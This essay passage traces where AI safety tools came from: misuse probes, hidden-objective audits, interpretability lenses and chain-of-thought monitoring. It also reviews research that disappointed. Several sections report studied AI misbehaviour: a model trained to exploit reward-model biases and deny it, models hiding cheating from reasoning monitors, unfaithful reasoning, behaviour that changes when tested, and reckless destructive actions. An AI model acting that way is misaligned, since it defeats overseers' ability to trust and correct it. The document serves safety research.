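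The researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Their paper calls this a "shadow deployment", which usually means running a system on real traffic without letting it change the answers. Anthropic's general-audience announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes it only as a month of deployment. The paper also says, however, that the system is used to guard Sonnet 4.5.

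The announcement also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% measured for the original system in 2025. In the paper's comparison, a rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop was closer to a third. Two intermediate versions without probes refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The saving in computation is more impressive, since the final system needed 3.5% of the older system's extra computation. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

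Hired attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. By the standards of the field, this is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, though only for one subject and the attackers who took part. An earlier version without probes had also withstood the paid attackers, but experts outside that program then broke it with a lot of effort and automated tools.

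Anthropic now also uses probes to monitor Claude Mythos Preview for several categories of cyber misuse, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity chapter in that model's system card. Linear probes are the first of the undirected findings considered so far to become a regular safety tool.

### Why the simplest method got furthest

Developers could specify exactly what a misuse probe should find and label thousands of examples of it. A sparse autoencoder has to account for everything in the activations, without labels, before anyone can use it to look for content about weapons. In the two-dimensional case, the autoencoder had to find the amounts of all three features, while the probe only had to detect A. That difference probably explains more of the head-to-head results than any flaw in the theory that features are directions, which both methods assume.

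A probe can also be useful even if it is wrong fairly often. When it mistakenly passes a harmless conversation to a better classifier, the user never notices, so developers could deploy it long before it was accurate enough to decide alone. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) likewise gives low cost as the appeal of probes, and lists detecting deception and misuse among their uses.

The word "simplest" needs some qualification, because the plain linear probe did badly on Gemini's long prompts and the better designs contain small neural networks. Anthropic's probe is linear, but a larger classifier produced its training labels and another checks what the probe flags. Kramár's team started from an attention probe that Kantamneni's paper on sparse autoencoders had used as a baseline. The people who moved to probes knew the more ambitious methods well. Neel Nanda, who had worked on grokking,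 coauthored Kantamneni's paper, DeepMind's negative results and the Gemini study.

It is harder to say how much of this success is due to research done out of curiosity. Alain and Bengio's paper preceded the deployed systems by about nine years, and the people who built them cite it. But training a linear classifier on a network's activations is an obvious idea, and engineers who needed a filter that used little compute would very likely have thought of it themselves. Language researchers contributed years of evidence about what such classifiers can detect, and warnings about how to interpret them. The research on sparse coding was probably harder to replace, since few people looking for a misuse filter would have invented its objective, but so far it has been less useful.

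Probes also take effort to maintain, because they have to be trained for each model and task, and developers replace models every few months. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* trained 768 probes to test whether running the same model with a different batch size or numerical precision would disrupt them, and found the resulting differences harmless for probes that read the prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studies the larger change from one model to its successor, and reports that probes can still work after some of these changes even though the activation space rotates. It also recommends comparing any new probe with a text-only classifier, on prompts whose wording does not reveal the answer.

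That comparison matters because researchers originally hoped probes would reveal what a model's words do not. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this with monitors more powerful than linear probes. These monitors were small trainable additions to the model that could read all of its earlier computation. They had to tell whether a hint from the user, or an instruction hidden in a document, had changed the model's answer. Some read activations from the original run, and others read activations from a rerun in which the researchers had paraphrased the text, changed its formatting or added a system prompt.

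Monitors given the original activations detected the effect of a user's hint with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC was 0.95 to 0.97 for monitors given the same words in a different format and 0.87 to 0.91 for those given a paraphrase. Across both tasks, the original activations improved on the best alternative by at most 0.014. Anyone with the transcript and the same model could therefore have obtained most of what the monitors detected.

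This hardly matters for a misuse filter, because the harmful request is in the text and the probe's advantage is that it needs little compute. It matters much more for deception, where a safety team wants to know something that isn't in the transcript. Oldfield and colleagues found a larger advantage for the original activations in cases where paraphrasing the input changed what the model did. In those cases, the wording alone is a poor guide to the model's behavior. But they are a minority, and the experiments covered short answers from models of up to 32 billion parameters with written reasoning switched off.

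## Which tools appear in audits and system cards

One can trace the tools that safety teams use today back to their origins, whatever those are, instead of following findings forward to their uses. One blind audit from 2025 and the published safety documents for four models released in 2026 provide a small sample.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had given a language model a bad aim and asked teams of researchers who didn't know the aim to identify it.

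The aim concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks and his coauthors invented 52 biases and attributed them to reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They added documents describing these biases to the model's training text, then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They then trained it not to admit this.

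Four teams then had three days to investigate. Three received the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not find the objective. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioral attacks and searches of the training data. They searched for relevant text directly, which is simpler than calculating influence functions.

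At least one of the tools that worked came from research done without safety motivation, since sparse autoencoders go back to the study of the visual cortex. But we can't tell from the exercise how much they contributed, because the winners also had the model's parameters and training data, which the loser lacked. The training data also contained documents that nearly explained the objective, and a developer whose model picked up a bad objective by accident would probably find nothing so explicit.

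Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an AI agent with similar tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another program pooled the findings of many agents.

### Tracing the tools of 2026

Anthropic's main alignment test for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is an automated behavioral audit. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as a suite of thousands of simulated scenarios and the company's most comprehensive alignment test.

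Anthropic has also looked inside its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, names three tools for this: sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs, and activation oracles. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features raised or lowered which others on the way to a particular answer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

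Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to screen transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the model's system card. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, describes two more tools. Anthropic made "emotion vectors" by comparing the model's activations on stories whose characters felt different emotions. Adding positive emotion vectors increased the model's destructive actions, and adding negative ones reduced them. An "activation verbalizer" described activations in words, much as an activation oracle does, but its descriptions could be fabricated.

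OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. It also lists automated red-teaming and alignment evaluations that can block the model's use inside the company.

The table traces these tools back by four rules:

1. Count every automated method that the documents name for finding out how one of the four models behaves, or why. Leave out filters that only block requests, tests that people do by hand and ordinary software practice, such as replaying old jailbreaks.
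2. Count a combination of tools under its parts.
3. Trace each method to the earliest research that took the same basic step and that later researchers built on.
4. Classify that research by the aim its authors stated.

| Tool | Model | Earliest ancestor | Aim of that work | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Sparse coding, 1996 | Explain cells in the visual cortex | Undirected |
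| Emotion vectors | Mythos Preview | Word-vector arithmetic, 2013 | Process language better | Undirected |
| Activation oracle, activation verbalizer | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Probes, 2015–16 | Learn what each layer encodes | Undirected |
| Attribution graphs | Opus 4.6 | Circuits in image classifiers, 2020 | Understand networks | Unclear |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | Written solutions to algebra problems, 2017 | Solve the problems | Undirected |
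| Automated red-teaming | GPT-6 Astra | Attacks on spam filters, 2004 | Computer security | Undirected |
| Automated behavioral audit | Opus 5.5 | Language models that test other language models, 2022 | Find harmful answers | Safety-motivated |
| Alignment evaluations | GPT-6 Astra | AI Safety Gridworlds, 2017 | Test agents for unsafe behavior | Safety-motivated |

Five of the eight tools go back to undirected research and two to safety-motivated research. One of those two dates from 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write test questions for another. The other is DeepMind's gridworlds, small simulated environments that tested, for example, whether an agent would let people switch it off.

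Attribution graphs are hard to classify because Chris Olah's team presented its circuits research as science, but Olah had already written about AI safety. Barez and colleagues point out a parallel from the 1990s, when researchers extracted simple rule-following machines from recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. They say only that today's circuit research "resonates" with that work, which isn't evidence that one led to the other. Counting resemblance would raise the undirected total to six. If an ancestor had to involve language models, automated red-teaming would probably go back to Perez's work, and the total would fall to four. The exact proportion means little because the sample is small and the rules are debatable, but undirected research has a substantial share under any of these rules.

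The shares look different when tools are weighted by importance. In the Claude audits, the tools that grew out of research without a safety motivation are those that examine a model's internals, but Anthropic's headline result for Opus 5.5 comes from the behavioral audit. The contents list of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview also puts many tests for factual errors, bias towards the model's own work, hidden abilities and evasion of safeguards before the section on internals. Most of these tests judge the model by what it writes or does.

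The documents also rarely show whether a tool changed a decision. For example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it knew these actions were transgressive. This finding is useful because a model that knowingly breaks a rule needs a different remedy from one that misunderstands it. But Anthropic could have seen the actions without interpretability, and it released the model anyway.

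*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar complaint about a later card. In the procedure it describes, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioral audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model privately treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence linked that belief to a specific choice. Opus 5.5 scored that high on 36% of transcripts, and Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, on 43%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the belief changed the behavior, or even in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the audit's good results.

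Anthropic tried to measure the effect in Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested, and saw modest changes in behavior, the commentator thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes its decisions about risk thresholds by overall judgment. If so, removing any single test may not have changed the outcome, and outsiders have little to check the judgment against. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested before release whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but did not assess the model's alignment.

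### Written reasoning

Chain of thought, the most widely understood tool in the table, began as a way to get better answers. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it is asked for 47 × 36 and shows no working, it has to do the whole multiplication before it starts to answer. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, those numbers become part of its input, and it only has to add them.

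In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues trained networks to write out solutions to algebra problems. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained language models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad", because the models were bad at tasks such as adding long numbers and predicting what a program would do. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that they could get a large model to write out its steps without special training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. They called this chain-of-thought prompting. It raised the accuracy of Google's largest model on a set of school mathematics problems from 17.9% to 56.9%.

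Wei and his coauthors also tested whether chain-of-thought prompting worked because of the written reasoning or just because it gave the model more computation. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, it did about as well as it did with no reasoning at all. This matters for oversight because if a model needs the written steps to reach its answer, someone who reads them sees part of how it got there. The researchers' main aim was performance, but they listed this insight into the model's behavior as one of the method's advantages. They cautioned that it did not fully explain the computation.

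Developers made their models reason in words because it improved the answers. Safety researchers soon noticed, and in August 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing language models by reading their reasoning and keeping that reasoning honest. The field might have arrived at something similar on its own, since the nonprofit Ought had been studying how to break hard questions into small steps that people could check since 2018. But it would have been difficult to persuade developers to make their models reason in words for the sake of safety alone.

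Tests of whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer gave mixed results. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". Models became more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using them only about a quarter of the time. Written reasoning can therefore leave out a cause of the answer, particularly when the model doesn't need to write it down.

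Reading a model's reasoning can still catch a lot. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalized the monitored model heavily enough for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. They therefore advised developers not to train directly on the reasoning, even though doing so might look like an improvement. That advice came from safety research, and researchers who cared only about accuracy would have had little reason to look for it.

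Later that year, researchers from several organizations, including OpenAI, described the method as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. By August 2026 OpenAI was expanding its use of chain-of-thought monitoring. A month later it said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it wants to preserve this kind of monitoring, and that the result shows the need for auditing techniques that do not depend on it. It also reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This drop is good news if the flags are based on actions, but it is harder to interpret if they depend on reasoning that has become less informative.

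Several safety experts also worried about Astra's design, which according to Fortune (2026) uses looped transformers. These pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model does more computation before writing anything. The experts were less concerned about Astra itself than that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged the company's chief scientist to lead an industry standard on the subject.

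Written reasoning is therefore in regular safety use, but developers could lose the ability to monitor it if they find a more efficient way for models to reason. They would be replacing it for the same kind of reason they adopted it, which was to improve performance. Sparse coding doesn't have this problem, because it would still work if neuroscientists lost interest in it.

### A theory of conscious access

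One candidate technique beyond chain of thought draws on psychology. In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain runs many specialized processes separately, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a "global workspace" that all of them can read. To explain consciousness in people, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on networks of neurons. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits their model with inspiring much of the research that followed at the company.

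Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether a language model has something that plays a role similar to the global workspace in the brain. Global workspace theory gave them properties to look for. People can report what is in the workspace, call it to mind deliberately, reason with it and use it for many different tasks. The workspace holds only a small part of what the brain is processing.

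They began with reportability and looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Let h be the activation at some layer and h_final the activation at the last one. The method works as follows:

1. For a given prompt, calculate how a small change in h would change h_final at the same position and at later ones. This gives a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian.
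2. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix J for the layer. Averaging keeps the model's general tendency to say a word and removes what is peculiar to one context.
3. Multiply a new activation h by J, then apply the model's usual final step, which turns h_final into a score for every token it knows.
4. Read off the words with the highest scores.

An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies the final step directly to h. Suppose the final step maps the first of two numbers to "cat" and the second to "spider", and h, the activation in a middle layer, is (3, 0). The logit lens gives "cat". But if the later layers usually move the first number into the second position, multiplying h by J gives (0, 3), and the new method, the Jacobian lens, gives "spider". An anonymous blogger introduced the logit lens in 2020, so the Jacobian lens has a precursor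 in interpretability as well as one in psychology.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words that were in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "halfway" and "done" while the model counted to five. In alignment tests, it showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" when the model's output mentioned nothing of the kind. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on a model trained to cater to the biases of reward models, an aim much like the one Marks's teams had to find, and it showed "reward" and "bias".

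The group suppressed these representations to test whether they affected the model's behavior. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's plain-language account gives a simple example of the flexibility the theory predicts. Once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

In the experiment most relevant to audits, representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared when the model seemed to recognize a test. Removing them sometimes brought out malicious behavior the model had not otherwise shown. This is the kind of measurement cheema asks for, because it compares what a model does with and without the belief that someone is testing it. This comparison isn't yet routinely reported for each new model.

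The theory also suggested a new way to train models. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted might change how it thinks when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and his colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior improved in the original situations, though they had not trained that behavior directly. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement.

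It is debatable how much of this required the theory. An engineer could have derived the lens from the logit lens without having heard of Baars, but would have had less reason to test for deliberate control or to try the training method. The fit with the brain is also partial, since Gurnee and colleagues found no clear counterpart to its separate input processors or its feedback loops. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result does not settle whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the findings with Anthropic over several rounds while Gurnee and colleagues were still revising their paper, and some of the revisions responded to Dehaene and Naccache's questions.

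The basic lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. Its inventors call it approximate and incomplete, so finding no suspicious words does not show an auditor that the model has no suspicious aims.

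## Research that was expected to help safety and mostly did not

Every tool in the 2026 safety documents grew out of earlier research that eventually proved useful. An estimate of how often research proves useful must also include the fields that looked promising but led to little. Safety researchers left a partial record of these in several lists, published between 2015 and 2020, of work they expected to help.

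### The forecasts

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) was the most prominent list of research expected to help safety. It first appeared in 2015, alongside an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. For AI systems of the near future, it recommended verification (proving that a system meets a formal requirement), better security, and ways for people to keep control. For much more capable systems, it suggested inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they act, as well as containers to isolate dangerous systems, anomaly detection, and systems designed not to resist being switched off. At least one of these suggestions became standard practice, since developers now routinely run AI agents in isolated environments. They would probably have adopted this from computer security anyway.

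In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and their coauthors started from problems and looked for existing techniques that might solve them. One problem was side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase because it is in the way. A possible remedy might be to penalize empowerment, a measure of how much information an agent's actions can send into its future surroundings. Other researchers had rewarded agents for having more of it.

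Amodei and his coauthors also explained why simply penalizing an agent's empowerment would fail. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because it can either press the button or leave it alone. An agent with eight possible actions gets three bits if a bystander writes down which one it takes, although almost nothing in the world changes. A penalized agent might even smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. The eight tools traced in the 2026 documents do not include such a penalty.

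In 2016, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research nonprofit, published an agenda called *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It addressed a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and grows out of existing machine learning, which is roughly what happened. But MIRI did little of the work. According to comments under *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, key researchers left, and the institute mostly didn't find the problems tractable enough to concentrate on.

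The 2020 post listed eight kinds of academic work, beginning in 2000, that already seemed relevant to alignment. It also called transparency the most obvious example of research that serves both ordinary engineering and alignment, since six of the eleven alignment proposals current at the time relied on it.

### Saliency maps

Many researchers at the time equated transparency with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. They hoped the maps would help developers debug models and find hidden biases, and companies meet legal demands for explanations. They often judged a map by whether it looked right.

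Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that don't rely on looks:

- **Random weights.** Replace the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and redraw the map at each stage. A map that explains what the network learned should change.
- **Random labels.** Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a properly trained network.

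Guided BackProp, a popular method that follows the gradient back through the network and discards negative values on the way, produced nearly the same pictures when the network's weights were randomized. So did a variant called Guided GradCAM. These pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in an image without using a network. The plain gradient, which Simonyan's group used in 2013, passed both tests, as did the original GradCAM.

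With other methods, randomizing the model's weights changed the numbers in the map but not how it looked. One of these methods multiplies each pixel by its gradient. Suppose an image has four pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1), and a linear model gives them the weights (3, −2, 2, −1). The map is (0, 0, 2, −1). With the random weights (−1, 4, −2, 3), it becomes (0, 0, −2, 3). Both signs have flipped, but someone looking only at the size of the values sees two bright pixels on a blank background each time, because the picture comes mostly from the image.

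Adebayo and his coauthors gave a medical example. If an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the 2018 sanity checks depend on the images used. When pictures contained both a digit and another shape, the maps highlighted whichever one the network had been trained to name. The plain gradient and Guided BackProp both passed this version of the test. In a photograph with one main object, a good map and an edge detector may highlight much the same pixels, so the 2018 test may have been too harsh on some methods. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows what the correct map for a real network looks like.

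The random-weights test has held up better than the saliency maps that failed it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reported a method that passed, and researchers still ran the test on the new methods in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Saliency maps have disappointed as an auditing tool, including in Casper's experiments with planted triggers. A commenter under *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, who was testing AI systems in hospital radiology clinics, guessed that more than 90% of explainability research had very little value for understanding how models work. The commenter had found few non-trivial cases where it had exposed a failure or a bias.

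### Disentangled representations

A disentangled representation stores each independent property of the input in a separate number. For pictures of simple shapes, one number might hold the size and another the position. Someone could then read or change one property at a time, which is close to what Olah's team hoped for, units with one meaning each. Researchers also expected models with such representations to learn new tasks from fewer examples, and they wanted to get these representations from unlabeled images.

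Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. A special case shows why:

1. Suppose size s and position p vary independently, each following the same bell curve centered on zero, and together determine every picture.
2. Define two mixtures, a = (s + p)/√2 and b = (s − p)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same bell curve.
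3. Since s and p can be calculated from a and b, a program that starts from a and b can produce exactly the same pictures, equally often.
4. Someone who has only the pictures can't tell which pair the world really varies by. A representation that separates s from p mixes up a and b, and the reverse.

Raising s by 1 while holding p fixed changes a and b by 0.71 each. Locatello and his coauthors proved that such mixtures exist for any two or more independent, continuously varying properties, whether or not they follow bell curves.

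"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" (2019) tested six leading methods on seven datasets, with six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting. This produced 12,600 models, which would take about two and a half years to compute on one graphics processor. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers could not identify the good models without labels, and they found no sign that better-disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn a new task.

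The theorem does not rule out disentanglement in every case, as the same group stressed in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). Real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit, and some supervision may supply information that the images lack.

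Sparse autoencoders make assumptions of this sort, namely that features combine by addition and that only a few are present at once. An input with s = 1 and p = 0 has a total amount of 1 when described by s and p. Described by the mixtures, it has 0.71 of each and a total of 1.41, so a sparsity penalty is lower for the first description. The assumptions may be false for a given model, and the features these autoencoders learn also depend on their random starting points. Safety research still uses the concept of disentanglement, but the method came from sparse coding.

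### Inverse reinforcement learning

Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores what an agent does, and searches for behavior that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and looks for the reward function. It appeals for alignment because nobody can write down everything a cleaning robot should take into account, but perhaps the robot could learn it by watching people.

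The standard methods for inferring preferences from behavior assume that people act optimally, or nearly optimally with random mistakes, but real people make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore describes a person by a reward and a planner that turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions, such as someone always picking chocolate over fruit.

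| Planner | Value of chocolate | Value of fruit | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 1 | 0 | Serve chocolate |
| Picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | Hide the chocolate |
| Always picks chocolate, whatever its value | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three rows predict the behavior perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help. Earlier researchers had found milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward does not change which action is best.

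Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that a learner cannot rule out the second and third rows, implausible as they look, by preferring the simplest explanation. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A planner that just repeats the observed behavior needs little more than a description of that behavior, so it is among the simplest explanations. A realistic account of human biases takes a longer program. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so an account of what a person wants and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

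The argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has agreed on what counts as a reasonable one. Still, only an odd language would make the problem disappear. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't provide. People seem to share some of these assumptions already, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

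Safety researchers got this result while testing an idea that their own field had adopted, and the idea is still useful in narrow settings. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports that a method derived from it, inverse reward design, avoids side effects to some degree. The method treats the reward a designer wrote down as incomplete evidence of what the designer wanted.

Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare two answers and train a reward model on their choices. They assume that people mostly pick the better answer and otherwise err at random. If people consistently prefer to be flattered, the reward model learns to score flattery highly, and collecting more comparisons from the same people would only reinforce this error.

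### Formal verification

In 2015 Russell and his coauthors cited seL4, an operating-system kernel whose code a computer had checked against a formal specification, and hoped for similar guarantees about AI systems. They could cite only some early work on verifying neural networks, and they said much remained to be done.

Neural network verification usually aims for certified robustness, the guarantee that researchers also sought against adversarial examples. An exact proof has to consider two cases for every ReLU unit whose input could fall either above or below zero under the allowed changes to the network's input. Thirty such units can produce 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and a large network has millions of units.

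Verifiers save time by tracking ranges of values instead of checking cases separately. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each compute 2x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, always getting 0. A verifier that tracks only each unit's range, 0.8 to 1.2, can only place the difference between −0.4 and 0.4. Errors like this grow from layer to layer until the range is too wide to prove anything, so modern verifiers split into cases only where the ranges are too loose.

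Verification tools have improved since 2015. α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, can handle image networks with millions of parameters, according to its developers. But large language models have many billions, and the proofs for image networks cover only tiny changes to particular images.

Size may be an easier obstacle than specifying what to verify. Russell and colleagues pointed out that a verification theorem shows only that a system will meet certain requirements if its environment meets certain assumptions. Both the requirements and the assumptions can be wrong. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to collect as much dirt as possible can comply by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up. A commenter under the 2020 post, who was skeptical of formal methods, made the same point about neural networks. Nobody has a formal specification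 for recognizing kittens, let alone for not manipulating people. Verification researchers favor resistance to small input changes partly because it is one of the few desirable properties they can formally specify.

Russell's group also raised a problem for systems that rewrite themselves. Such a system might try to prove that its successor is safe before switching to it. The obvious proof would have to show that the successor's reasoning is sound, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a powerful, consistent formal system from proving this about a system as strong as itself.

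### Double descent and lottery tickets

These two findings were popular with people who wanted to know why large networks work. A good answer would have mattered for safety, because many different networks can fit the same training data, and which one training produces also determines whether a model has learned the intended goal or one that only looks like it.

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls as a model grows, rises once the model is big enough to memorize noise, then falls again at still larger sizes. The textbook account includes only the first fall and the rise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to the second fall. Curve fitting illustrates the cause. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can go through ten noisy points in only one way, and it may swing wildly between them. With hundreds of adjustable numbers, many curves go through all ten points,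 and the fitting method can produce a smoother one.

The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published the same year, holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task equally well alone. They found these "tickets" in four steps:

1. Train the full network.
2. Delete the connections with the smallest weights.
3. Return the remaining weights to their values from before training.
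4. Train this smaller network.

The procedure shows that tickets exist but saves no training, because it starts by training the full network. Researchers have looked for ways to find tickets in advance, with limited success.

Jeffares and van der Schaar found that the founding papers on three such puzzles, double descent, lottery tickets and grokking, had 7,272 citations between them by June 2025. In 2024, 389 papers at three leading conferences mentioned at least one of these puzzles. Yet researchers no longer expect double descent to appear in models trained with the regularization that developers normally use, and it has generally not shown up in studies of how language models improve with size. Frankle, who co-wrote the lottery ticket paper, said in 2023 that people should not be working on lottery tickets "as a research area", though he thought the paper held lessons for how to do science.

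Both findings were useful, though mostly for efficiency and theory. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, lottery tickets influenced methods for compressing networks or fine-tuning only a few of their parameters, and double descent led researchers to rethink memorization. Neither finding has produced a safety tool, so both count as phenomena, or at best concepts.

### Grading the 2020 list

The five cases are all well-known disappointments, so they can't give a success rate. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* includes a list that is fairer to use, because somebody else compiled it, and short enough to grade. Each entry gets the highest outcome level that it, or later work building on it, had reached by 2026. Methods for training a model to behave well and methods for testing a model both count as safety tools here.

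| Entry | What it is | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI (2000) | Mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent | Concept in use |
| Gödel machines (2003) | Programs that rewrite themselves after proving the change is an improvement | Concept in use |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (2004–16) | Inferring rewards from behavior | Concept in use |
| Imitation learning | Copying demonstrations | Tool: fine-tuning on examples of good answers |
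| Active learning (2009, 2014) | Agents that learn from people's feedback | Tool: training on human preferences |
| Empowerment (2005) | Measure of an agent's control over its surroundings | Concept in use |
| Adversarial training (2015) | Training on inputs that fooled the model | Working method |
| Michael Wooldridge's research | Game theory for groups of agents | Concept in use |

Two of the eight became tools in regular use, and another is a working method. That is better than "mostly did not" might suggest, but the count depends heavily on which tools qualify. Both tools are training methods that also make chatbots more useful, so developers would want them even if they didn't care about safety. If only tools for inspecting, testing or monitoring models count, none of the eight qualifies. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind also did much of the work of turning human feedback into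 a practical training method in 2017, so the credit is shared.

The list probably makes academic research look better than it was, because it consists of things its compiler happened to know and already thought relevant. This is the same survivorship problem on a smaller scale. A list of everything that looked promising in 2015 would include many more entries with low grades. "Concept in use" is also a generous grade, since someone in safety research reasons with almost any well-known idea.

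Grading safety-motivated research by the same rule would help. The post's writer judged two ideas from the safety community in 2019 more significant than anything on the academic list. One was comprehensive AI services, a picture of advanced AI as many separate services instead of a single agent. The other was mesa-optimizers, trained models that pursue goals of their own. Both would also be graded as concepts.

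### The case for the disappointments

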